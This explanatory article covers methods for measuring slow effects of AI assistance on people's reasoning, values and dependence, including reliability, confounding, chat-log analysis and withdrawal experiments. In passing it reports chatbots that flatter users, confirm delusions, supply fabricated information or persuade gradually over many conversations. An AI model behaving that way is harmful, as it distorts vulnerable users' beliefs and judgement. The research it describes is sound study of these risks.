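# Measuring slow cumulative effects of AI assistance on human cognition and values

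## What is a slow cumulative effect, and why is it hard to detect?

A slow cumulative effect of AI assistance is a lasting change in a person's reasoning, beliefs or ability to manage without AI that builds up over months or years of use, in steps too small to detect in any single session. The change could be harmful or beneficial, or there may be none. Researchers in psychology, education and human-computer interaction have started to look for such effects because systems that write, explain and advise went from novelty to habit within about four years. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users.

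Ruth, a hypothetical claims handler at an insurance company, has drafted every work email with AI for three years. Her habit is ordinary, since US workers who use AI use it most often for writing, research and problem-solving, according to Gallup polls (Kemp, 2026, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). Ruth may have become a worse writer because she no longer practises working out what to say, or a better one because she has read and corrected several thousand competent drafts. She may put off writing when the system is down, or her opinions may have drifted towards those in its suggestions. Her writing may also be unchanged.

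Her sent folder can't settle the question, because she wrote every email in it with AI. A test without AI would show her unaided performance today, but hardly anyone has a matching test from three years ago. Asking her helps only a little. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 39% of US users of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) think they are becoming too dependent on them for answers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, found that three in ten US adults think chatbots help their productivity, while 5% think they hurt it. These people may be right, but none of them has seen how they would have turned out without AI.

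### Four changes that are easy to confuse

Ruth's emails may be better while AI is helping. Their quality reflects what Ruth and the system do together, so her own writing may have improved, declined or stayed the same.

Now suppose she works with AI for one morning, then writes a letter on her own that afternoon. If the letter is worse or better than it would have been without the morning's help, that difference is a carryover effect, meaning a change in the person that remains after the help has ended. One session can produce it, and it may be gone by the next day.

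A cumulative effect is a carryover effect that grows with repeated exposure. To show one, a researcher has to compare different doses of AI use, measured in sessions, hours or tasks, and find a larger change after the larger dose. A change after one session does not establish that three hundred sessions would produce a bigger one, because people adapt and the effect of each session may fade before the next.

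A population can change in ways that its individual members do not. The average quality of office workers' unaided writing could fall without any worker getting worse, if experienced writers retire and their replacements never learned to write well. The average could also hold steady while half the workers improve and half decline. AI can also affect people who never use it. Ruth's colleagues, for example, read her AI-assisted emails all day and may copy the style.

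Replacements who never learned a skill should be distinguished from workers who lost it. Ruth wrote well for fifteen years before she had AI, so if she writes badly now, she has lost a skill, which researchers call deskilling. A graduate who has drafted with AI since the first day of work may score just as low on a writing test without having lost anything. To establish deskilling, a researcher needs an earlier score from the same person. An earlier score doesn't help with the graduate, so the researcher needs to compare them with similar graduates who learned without AI. The remedies probably differ too, since Ruth may need only practice, while the graduate needs teaching.

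### The comparison nobody can observe

An effect is a difference between two outcomes, only one of which ever happens. If Y is Ruth's score on a writing test without AI, then:

effect on Ruth = Y(after three years with AI) − Y(after the same three years without AI)

The term after the minus sign is the counterfactual, which is how the same person would have developed without AI. Her score from three years ago is a poor substitute for it. Suppose ordinary experience would have raised her score by 20 points without AI, but it rose by 12 with AI. A before-and-after comparison would show a gain of 12 points, even though AI left her score 8 points lower than it would have been.

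Researchers cannot recover the counterfactual for one person, but they can estimate its average for a group. The standard method is random assignment, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. For example, an insurer might toss a coin for each of 2,000 new employees to decide who receives an AI writing tool. Because the tosses are unrelated to talent or ambition, the employees without the tool show roughly how the others would have developed without it.

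In *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on personalised chatbots, participants came to see the chatbot as more competent and more useful over successive sessions, and they felt closer to it. These changes were similar in size in every group. Without a comparison group, researchers might well have attributed them to personalisation, when they came with repeated sessions anyway.

When people choose for themselves whether to use AI, comparisons of users and non-users are subject to confounding, in which a third factor influences both AI use and the outcome and so produces a misleading association. Income is one example. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) gives Census Bureau figures from June 2025, when 40.2% of US households with incomes under $25,000 had recently used AI, compared with 76.7% of those with incomes of $150,000 or more. Richer people also tend to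 do better on tests of reading and writing. If users start 5 points ahead of non-users on a writing test and using AI lowers their scores by 2, a survey will show the users 3 points ahead, and a careless reader will conclude that AI improves writing.

Tests use different scales, so researchers usually state effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out a group's scores are. If scores have an SD of 100 points, a 5-point effect is 0.05 SD. An effect of 0.2 SD would move someone from the middle of a typical group to about the 58th percentile.

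### Why a small yearly change escapes notice

Suppose that AI assistance lowers Ruth's unaided writing ability by 0.03 SD a year (a figure chosen only for illustration). On a test with an SD of 100, she would lose 9 points in three years. But her scores also vary randomly, depending on things like how well she slept and whether the topic suits her. Even with a reliability of 0.9, which is high, the error in a single score has an SD of 100 × √(1 − 0.9), or about 32 points, and the error in the difference between two scores has an SD of about 45. A 9-point loss would therefore be detectable only in an average over a great many people, yet a decline at that rate could matter a good deal if it continued for twenty years.

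Researchers cannot reliably estimate a slow effect by running a short study and extrapolating from the result. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, warns that people may rate a tool too highly because it is new. It treats this as less of a problem in long evaluations, though its example of a long evaluation lasts one week. People also change how they use a tool as they get to know it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), which relates people's motives for using AI to problematic use a year later, draws on earlier research to argue that early evaluations may not reflect how people eventually fit AI into their routines.

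Other changes during the same three years also make the effect of AI hard to isolate. Ruth's employer may have reorganised, or she may be getting twice as much email. Schools were recovering from pandemic closures during the first years of chatbots. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) notes that AI developers face the same problem when they try to trace long-term outcomes to particular model behaviours, because users encounter AI alongside many other personal, social and environmental influences. It adds that diary studies and panel studies, which measure the same people repeatedly, are hard to run on a large scale. This is a problem because detecting small effects requires large samples.

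The comparison is harder still when people choose how much to use AI, because heavy users differ from everyone else before any effect begins. Age is the plainest difference. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) reports daily use among 31% of Americans aged 18 to 29, 34% of those aged 30 to 49, 19% of those aged 50 to 64, and 7% of those 65 and over. Use also varies by occupation. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that 16% of US employees used AI at work every day in August 2026, compared with 44% in technology and 29% in finance. Other differences, such as the quality of management, are harder to see. Gallup found that, in organisations that have adopted AI, employees whose managers actively support its use are 1.7 times as likely to use it often, and 7.4 times as likely to agree strongly that AI gives them more chances to do what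 they do best. Gallup takes this as a reason to equip managers, but good managers could equally be producing both more AI use and more contented staff, with AI contributing little to the contentment.

People with no exposure at all are getting scarce, at least in rich countries. About half of US adults told Gottfried and colleagues in February 2026 that they do not use chatbots, but six in ten adults read the AI summaries above search results, and another tenth are not sure whether they have. The non-users are also an unusual group. They include roughly three-quarters of Americans over 65, and six in ten non-users give lack of interest as a major reason. In Britain, more than half of adults report using AI daily, according to survey figures in *Tailored to you*. Poorer countries have many more unexposed people. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts use in early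 2026 at 15.4% of working-age people in the Global South and 27.5% in the North. But a clerk in a country with little AI differs from Ruth in so many other ways that we could learn little about her by comparing them.

A study of cumulative effects needs to know how much each person has used AI over years, but even use in a single month is hard to measure. In February 2026, about a quarter of US adults told Pew that they used chatbots daily. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* (Edelman, 2026) reports that polling by the research group Epoch AI and the survey company Ipsos found only 8% using AI on at least six days a week in March, rising to 19% by August. Use is very unlikely to have fallen by two-thirds between February and March, so people probably answer differently when asked about their habits than when asked to count days. Researchers also can't simply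 extend the six-day series, because the top answer has been "5 or more days" since October, and *Polling on AI usage* (Epoch AI, 2026) cautions that new wording may affect comparisons between waves.

The treatment itself also changes during the study. When Ruth began, in late 2023, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and drafted text on request. By September 2026 OpenAI was introducing agents that take on ongoing responsibilities. An hour of use in the first year is a different exposure from an hour in the third, and by the time a five-year trial reports its results, the product it tested will have long been replaced. Researchers can record which system people used and when, but they can keep it constant only by giving participants a frozen version that fewer and fewer would want.

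### The case for measuring people over time

Most safety testing of AI examines what a model writes. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that it should also examine what happens to people who keep using the model. They point out that current methods in natural language processing, such as benchmarks, deliberate attacks on models, and training on people's immediate preferences between answers, catch faults visible at one moment, but some risks exist only as a trend. In their example, a user mentions signs of mental distress ten times. Within a single conversation this may be curiosity, but spread over ten weekly sessions it may point to something more serious, even though the amount of text is much the same.

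Mitchell and colleagues sort the long-term risks into four kinds. The cognitive risks are deskilling through cognitive offloading (handing a mental task to a tool) and misplaced trust in AI answers. The epistemic risks, which concern what people believe and want, are converging political or moral views, persuasion that happens a little at a time over many conversations, drifting goals and values, and delusions that a flattering chatbot reinforces. The socio-affective risks are emotional attachment to a chatbot and reliance on it that displaces human company. The clinical risks are worsening mental health and compulsive use. For each risk, they explain why it would not show up in a single session. Skills, for instance, decline through lack of practice, which chat transcripts don't record.

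That explanation of how deskilling works is plausible, but it is a hypothesis, and the support they list for it includes a 2008 study of satellite navigation. Their catalogue lists only harms, and it has no separate entry for skills a person never acquires. Yet they define a longitudinal effect as an impact that grows or only appears as the period of use lengthens, which would include improvements. A researcher who used the catalogue as a measurement plan would have nowhere to record that Ruth now writes better. The well-being scales they recommend elsewhere could measure some gains, but not the improvement in her writing.

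They also compare the available methods. Randomised trials can isolate a cause, but participants drop out and may behave differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations. The trials are also short. The controlled studies they describe lasted three to twelve weeks, compared with Ruth's three years. Simulated users, which are language models playing people, let researchers explore dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk, but long simulations drift into unrealistic stories and tend to rely on stereotypes. They seem especially weak for studying deskilling, since a model playing Ruth doesn't forget how to write when it stops practising and can only imitate a decline supplied by its designers or training data.

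Field studies observe real use, sometimes by very large numbers of people over long periods, but they are prone to confounding and depend on AI companies, which hold most of the data. Chat logs are also limited as evidence about skills, because they record only what Ruth does with AI, not what she can do without it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want researchers to collect conversations along with measurements of the people who had them, and developers to use the results in training.

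## How can reasoning, values and dependence be measured over years?

A researcher who wants to follow Ruth for years could test her without AI, survey her values, find out how hard it is for her to manage without AI, or read her chat logs. These methods measure different things, so a change in one may not appear in the others. For example, Ruth could get somewhat worse at writing letters without feeling dependent on AI.

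### Tests without AI

The most direct evidence about ability comes from an unaided test, in which Ruth has an hour to solve a set of problems without a chatbot. She might take a standard reasoning test such as Letter Series, in which people work out which letter continues a sequence like a-b-b-c-d-d-e-f-f (the answer is g). Researchers have decades of results from tests of this kind, but three years of AI-drafted emails may well not affect how well anyone continues a string of letters. A test built from Ruth's own work, such as explaining a refused claim to an angry customer, is more likely to detect a change, though its results would be less applicable to people in other jobs.

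Asking Ruth how capable she feels is a poor substitute for measuring her ability. Many of the cognitive scales that Mitchell and colleagues list record how much effort a task took or how competent people believe they are. Ruth may feel less competent than she did in 2023 simply because she now compares her first drafts with a chatbot's.

Unaided tests also don't measure what people do when they have a choice. Ruth may still be able to check the arithmetic in a settlement but no longer bother to. These tests also don't cover the skill of working with AI, such as noticing that a fluent draft cites the wrong policy, and she may have gained more there than she has lost elsewhere. A fair study would therefore test people both with and without AI. It would also repeat the unaided test after a week or two of practice, to help show whether people with a poor first result had lost the skill or were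 only out of practice.

### Questionnaires on values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the best-known questionnaires on values. His theory arranges ten basic values, including self-direction, security, tradition and benevolence, in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. In one version of the questionnaire, people read short portraits, such as one of someone who likes to think up new ideas and do things their own way, and rate on a six-point scale how much that person is like them. Some people rate everything highly, so researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each of their scores. The adjusted scores measure the person's priorities, such as how much more they care about security than about novelty.

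Schwartz's scale suits the study of slow, broad changes in values, for instance from openness towards caution, but it is much less suited to opinions. People with the same basic values often disagree about taxes, so someone could adopt a chatbot's view of inheritance tax without their score changing at all. A study of drifting beliefs therefore also needs questions on particular topics, which the researchers should choose in advance so that they aren't tempted to report only the opinions that happened to change. A study of values needs a comparison group, because priorities shift when people age, have children or lose a job.

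### Scales of dependence

Much of the research on AI dependence measures it by symptoms of addiction. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, compared scales of this type with what users mean by dependence. They surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week, and asked them directly whether they felt dependent on AI. Seventy-four somewhat or strongly agreed, but as a group they averaged on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale.

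People who called themselves dependent on chatbots still gave low ratings to statements describing dependence. For the statement that they could not bear to lose access to chatbots, their typical rating was 1 out of 5, the lowest possible and the same as everyone else's. For the statement that they relied too much on chatbots, it was 2 out of 4, compared with 1 for everyone else.

These young people mostly described habitual use. They turned to a chatbot first for nearly everything, to save time, and delegated learning, decisions and managing their own feelings to it. One had gone from writing code to reviewing it, and another felt a need to consult a chatbot before making any decision. Many said that their abilities and confidence were declining. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for anything like companionship. A person can rely on a chatbot in this way without much craving or distress,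 at least while it is available.

Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales don't capture how people experience dependence. But people may also call themselves dependent on chatbots the way they call themselves dependent on coffee, and the scales may be right to find few of them in serious trouble. The study can't show which explanation is correct because it didn't take the chatbots away or test anyone's skills. Still, on the dependence items that distinguished the groups, answers correlated with self-described dependence at about 0.4 to 0.5, so they put people in roughly the right order. For a study lasting years, the bigger worry is that so many people give the lowest answer. Their answers can't go down if their dependence falls, and a small rise may not be enough to move them up a whole point.

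In a survey from the summer of 2025, people who called themselves dependent used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but the two groups did not differ reliably in the length of their sessions. Measuring dose in hours alone could miss this difference in frequency. Participants came from a newsletter for Microsoft interns and from Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants. Because this is a single survey, it can't show whether frequent use came before the feeling of dependence or after it.

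Researchers could also measure dependence through behaviour, by taking AI away for a few days and recording whether people postpone their work, ask a colleague or break the rules and use it anyway. They could also ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a month. These methods come closer to measuring how hard it is to do without AI, but the difficulty may come from the job. If an employer has set a worker's quota on the assumption that she uses AI, she will struggle without it even if her skills are intact.

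### Traces in conversation logs

Chat logs record what people did at the time, and researchers can study millions of them without recruiting anyone. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They were looking for situational disempowerment, their term for the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Because a transcript seldom reveals what someone's values are, they mostly rated the potential for each of these.

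A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The upper two levels looked like this:

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms delusions or supplies fabricated information |
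| Value judgements | The user regularly relies on the AI to say what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI |
| Actions | The user regularly delegates some significant but isolated decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

Opus also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, relying on it, and being vulnerable, such as during a crisis.

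More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That standard is loose on a four-level scale, since a model rating of "mild" counts as matching a human rating of "moderate". The screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have passed on. The rates are therefore rough. They also come from one company's product, and one of that company's models graded the others.

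Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential was rarer for value judgements and actions, though still above one in 10,000. Severe vulnerability was much more common, at about one in 300. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. The true figures are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice have little reason to go back and tell it.

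Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues tracked the rate using more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

People who rate conversations with a thumbs up or down are not typical users, and the mix of raters and complaints can change. The share of rated conversations that are worrying can therefore rise even if Claude's users are not gradually surrendering their judgement. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in one month, of which 50 are worrying and 400 are complaints about the model getting something wrong. If a better model cuts those complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, users rate 700 conversations, and the worrying share rises from 5% to about 7%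 although there are still only 50 worrying conversations.

Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility, and they also tested whether the rate rose because conversations had shifted towards high-risk personal topics. Conversations had shifted that way, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the shift can't be the whole explanation. Signs of vulnerability increased too. More vulnerable people may have started giving feedback, or the same people may have become readier to confide. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it built up over several months, which a release alone would not explain well. Researchers would have to follow the same users across conversations to find out whether individuals were changing, but this study examined each conversation separately.

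The scheme also leaves out loss of skill, which seems the most likely change in Ruth's case. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowering in itself, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Most of Ruth's drafting would score "none". User satisfaction ratings wouldn't reveal the loss either, since conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

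Some researchers hope to have a model estimate a person's traits or values from what they type. Mitchell and colleagues warn that, without proper validation, such scores are weak approximations tied to one context. The typed text may also not be the person's own. Ruth pastes AI-written drafts back into the chat for revision, so a model that estimated her values from those passages would partly be scoring a chatbot's prose.

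### How random error swamps individual change

Suppose the researcher settles on a good unaided test and gives it to Ruth twice, three years apart. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, with the rest being error. If the scores are equally spread out on both occasions, the reliability of the change between them is:

reliability of change = (r1 + r2 − 2c) / (2 − 2c)

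Here r1 and r2 are the reliabilities of the two tests, and c is the correlation between them. The formula follows from the variance of the difference between the scores, which is 1 + 1 − 2c when each test has a variance of 1. If the errors on the two days are unrelated, they contribute (1 − r1) + (1 − r2) of that variance. Subtracting this error leaves r1 + r2 − 2c, the part that reflects real differences in how much people changed.

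If two tests each have a reliability of 0.85 and correlate at 0.75, the reliability of the change in scores between them is (1.70 − 1.50) / (2 − 1.50) = 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. This means 60% of the variation in the measured changes is noise, even though each test is fairly reliable on its own. Subtracting one score from the other removes whatever stayed the same about each person, which was most of the real signal, but leaves the errors from both days.

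This much error makes one person's measured change unreliable. On a test with an SD of 100, the measured changes would have an SD of about 71, and error alone would have an SD of about 55. If Ruth's score falls by 50 points while the average person's stays level, the best estimate is that her ability fell by 20. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, there is more than a one-in-four chance that it didn't fall at all. The same error makes it harder to find out who changes most. A true correlation of 0.30 between AI use and decline would appear as about 0.19, even with a perfect record of everyone's AI use, which nobody has.

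Random error affects group averages far less, because one person's unusually high score offsets another's unusually low one. With 1,000 people assigned to use AI and 1,000 assigned to go without, the difference in average change would have a standard error of only about 3 points, so a loss of 9 points would probably show (a later section covers sample sizes). The average would show the loss even if AI lowered everyone's ability by exactly 9 points and nothing else changed. The change scores would then have a reliability of zero, because people would not differ in how much their ability had changed.

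Raising the reliability of each test from 0.85 to 0.95 would lift the reliability of the measured change to about 0.69, but would take more than three times as many questions. Testing people more often also helps, because a trend through six scores depends less on any one of them. But every extra sitting gives people more practice at the test, and errors from practice do not cancel out in a large sample.

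### Practice and new versions of a test

People tend to do better on a test they have taken before. They remember some of the questions, or they know the format and waste less time. Like the gains from ordinary experience, this improvement can hide a decline in ability caused by using AI.

A comparison group that takes the same tests corrects for most of the improvement that comes from practice. The correction is exact only if practice helps both groups equally, and AI use might change how much people learn from doing a task once. Researchers can estimate the effect of practice by recruiting new people in the third year and comparing their first scores with those of people who have taken the test before.

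Writing new questions prevents people from relying on their memory of the old ones, but the new set may be harder or easier. Long-running research on intelligence has faced this problem. *To g or Not to g?* (2026), a study of IQ scores collected from children over four decades, analysed differences between generations together with differences between three versions of the test, because either could look like a change in ability.

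### When the same score stops meaning the same thing

Even an unchanged test can come to measure something different. Measurement invariance rules this out, because it means that two people with the same underlying ability can expect the same score on each part of the test, regardless of the year they take it or the group they belong to.

IQ scores show how a failure of invariance can make change over time hard to interpret. They rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) examined rising scores on five tests, including those of Dutch adults between 1967 and 1999, and found that invariance between generations did not hold. Some subtests favoured one generation over another even at equal levels of the ability being measured, so the researchers could not attribute the rise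 simply to greater intelligence.

In *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores*, Fox and Mitchum (2014) propose that scores rose because later generations find it easier to match things that resemble each other only in an abstract way. In the series a-y-b-y-c-y-d-y, the repeated y helps the reader find the pattern, whereas the groups of three in a-b-b-c-d-d-e-f-f have no letters in common and share only the pattern itself. Fox and Mitchum compared two generations tested at the same ages but 20 years apart, and found that members of the later one handled the more abstract relations better than members of the earlier one with the same overall ability. Two people tested in different decades could therefore get the same number of answers right but have different strengths.

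AI could raise scores on a writing test without improving the reasoning behind the writing. Suppose the test asks people to reply to a customer, and examiners reward a clear opening, tidy paragraphs and a courteous close. Chatbots have now shown that template to almost everyone, so scores might rise between 2023 and 2026 even if nobody thinks harder about what the customer needs to know. Researchers can check whether people of equal overall ability score differently on any part of the test depending on the year or their use of AI, then drop those parts or adjust for the difference. Reporting skills separately also helps. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while different abilities became less closely linked, which makes a single total a poorer summary of a person.

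Passing the check doesn't show what caused a change in scores. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) reports that students' reasoning scores fell between 2012 and 2022 on a measure that did pass. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so chatbots can hardly have caused the fall. If testing had begun in 2022 and scores had kept falling, chatbots would have seemed the obvious cause.

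Questionnaires have a similar problem, because people reinterpret the scale over time. In 2023 Ruth used AI for a few emails a week and disagreed that she relied on it too much. In 2026 she uses it for all of them and still disagrees, because everyone in her office does the same. Her answer hasn't changed because her idea of "too much" has grown along with her reliance. News reports about dependence can have the opposite effect, if they lead people to describe old habits in alarming terms. A comparison group may not help, since heavy users' standards probably shift more than other people's. More concrete questions do help, such as how many of her last ten emails she started herself. Researchers can also have people rate the same fictional user every year, since a drift in those ratings would show that people's standards have changed.

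### Answers written by AI

Ruth may also use a chatbot while taking the researcher's survey at home. A reasoning test would then measure the chatbot's ability, and a values questionnaire would partly record the chatbot's opinions.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, for repeatedly pasting in outside text or admitting to using AI. They could not confirm who had used AI, and nobody on Prolific admitted to it. The flagged participants' answers typically covered four themes, compared with one for other participants, and resembled each other more closely. Enough such answers would make a population look more thoughtful and more uniform than it is.

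In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested 211 people in person as a benchmark for the online samples, and 2.4% of this group failed at least one of the five best checks for AI. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk participants appeared to find using AI to complete surveys much more acceptable than the in-person group did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Zhang and colleagues removed the suspect responses.

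Other researchers think the alarm is overdone. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a human probably hadn't written. At Mechanical Turk the figure was 16%. The political scientist Sean Westwood, whose work helped start the alarm, objects that Prolific has a financial stake and has not let outsiders examine its detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in a letter, *Reply to Westwood*, that critics confuse people who get help from AI with programs that complete surveys by themselves. Such a program would have to keep up a believable identity on a survey panel over time. A journal rejected the letter, and two of its authors have ties to Prolific.

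They are right to separate the two, but the distinction is only partly reassuring for a study lasting years. A panel of known people should keep out most programs, but it won't keep out Ruth and her chatbot, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may miss people who use AI only to improve their own answers. Heavy users are probably also the most likely to do this. If so, they would seem to reason better than they do, and their opinions would seem to converge on the chatbot's, even if AI hadn't changed them at all. Replacing questions with experimental tasks wouldn't solve the problem, since *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* demonstrates AI agents completing three common types of task. The researchers accept that their earlier evidence of such agents in real data was insufficient.

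Researchers studying cumulative effects can't simply delete every answer that sounds like a chatbot, because a filter based on style would remove the effects they are looking for along with the pasted answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) counts it as contamination when earlier exposure to AI has changed how participants write or think, even if they answer without help. That change is a nuisance in most experiments, but it is what these researchers want to measure.

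How people enter their answers is a better guide to whether they used AI than the style of the answers. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which show whether someone typed or pasted a reply. Asking people not to use AI costs nothing and may help a little. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants they asked and four of the 50 they didn't ask, but Rilla and colleagues cite an experiment in which up to 24% used AI despite such a request. For questionnaires, a request and a keystroke log may be enough. A test of unaided reasoning needs supervision, in person or by video, which makes it the most expensive of these measures to repeat for years.

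## How do people perform when AI help is taken away?

Researchers usually look for a carryover effect with a withdrawal test, in which people practise a task with AI and then do it alone. Everyone first solves a few problems unaided to establish a baseline. The researchers then randomly assign participants to practise with or without AI. Afterwards, both groups take the same unaided test.

The important comparison is between the two groups on that last test. People who have been getting answers from a chatbot will nearly always do worse once it is gone, but this shows only that the chatbot was useful. If they also do worse than people who never had it, practising with AI has taught them less or made them less willing to try.

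A lower score in the AI group doesn't mean anyone has lost a skill, because that group may still have improved with practice, only by less. Most withdrawal tests so far have measured how well people learn something new or refresh something they had partly forgotten, so they are more relevant to the graduate who has always drafted with AI than to Ruth.

### Fractions and reading questions

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three withdrawal tests with 1,222 people in total. In the first, 354 Americans from Prolific worked through 15 fraction problems. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had loaded it with each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and the last three problems served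 as the test. The control group did all 15 without AI. Participants in both groups saw the correct solution after a wrong answer and could skip problems, and their pay did not depend on right answers.

The other two experiments used the same design with some improvements. In each pair of figures below, the AI group comes first and the control group second.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
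|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Fractions | Fractions | Reading |
| People assigned | 191 / 163 | 349 / 318 | 104 / 97 |
| People excluded | 6 / 43 | 41 / 41 | 19 / 14 |
| Test problems solved | 57% / 74% | 71% / 77% | 76% / 89% |
| Difference in SD | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.42 |
| Test problems skipped | 20% / 11% | 10% / 7% | 8% / 1% |

Experiment 1 produced the largest difference, but the exclusions make it hard to trust. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Someone who couldn't add fractions would fail the second requirement in the control group, but could pass it in the AI group by asking for the answers. The AI group therefore probably kept weaker participants whose counterparts in the control group were excluded. If the excluded people would have solved a fifth of the test problems, including them would lower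 the control group's score from 74% to about 60% and the AI group's from 57% to about 56%, which would remove most of the gap.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and designed Experiment 2 to avoid it. Both groups took a pretest of three easy problems without AI, and the researchers excluded only people who failed the attention check or got all three problems wrong. They also gave the control group a sidebar showing pretest solutions that everyone had already seen, then removed it before the test, so both groups had the small disruption of losing something from the screen. The difference shrank to 0.20 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.36. On a three-problem test, that is equivalent to about one person in six solving one fewer problem.

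This is the most trustworthy of the three estimates, but one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was also a practice problem. The control group had worked on it alone a few minutes earlier, while many people in the AI group had probably copied the answer. Some of the gap may therefore come from the control group remembering that problem rather than being better at fractions.

In Experiment 3, people read two short texts and answered a question about how one author would respond to the other. They practiced on five questions and were tested on three. Five questions probably didn't make the control group better readers, although they may have learned what kind of answer was expected. A difference in effort is a more natural explanation. Liu and colleagues counted skipped questions as wrong, and the AI group skipped more of them, which could account for up to half of the 13-point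 gap.

The evidence that AI makes people give up sooner is weaker than the paper's title implies. The AI group skipped significantly more problems in Experiment 1, which had the uneven exclusions, and in Experiment 3, which was the smallest. In Experiment 2, the largest, the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance. Participants were also paid the same however many problems they solved, so they had little reason to persist, whereas Ruth would have to explain an unanswered complaint to her manager.

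### Answers and hints

At the end of Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used it. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who said they had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. This difference doesn't by itself show that answers do harm and hints don't.

But these people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have cared more about learning fractions to begin with. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast is not necessarily causal. The groups did not differ significantly on the pretest, but it consisted of three easy problems, which are a poor measure of how hard someone will work on a difficult one.

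The remaining 12% show how much this kind of self-selection could matter. These 37 people said they hadn't used the AI at all, so they had practised in much the same way as the control group. Yet they solved 89% of the test problems, 12 points more than the control group. AI help can hardly have caused this. People who turn down answers probably tend to be more able or more determined than average, and luck probably played some part because the group was so small. If self-selection can produce a 12-point gap between people who all practised alone, it could also produce the 11-point gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

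*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that several other trials have the same problem. Researchers randomly assign who may use AI, but only observe how people use it. To find out whether getting answers is worse than getting hints, they would have to randomly assign the type of help too.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second could also use GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. During practice, pupils with GPT Base did 48% better than the textbook group, and those with GPT Tutor did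 127% better.

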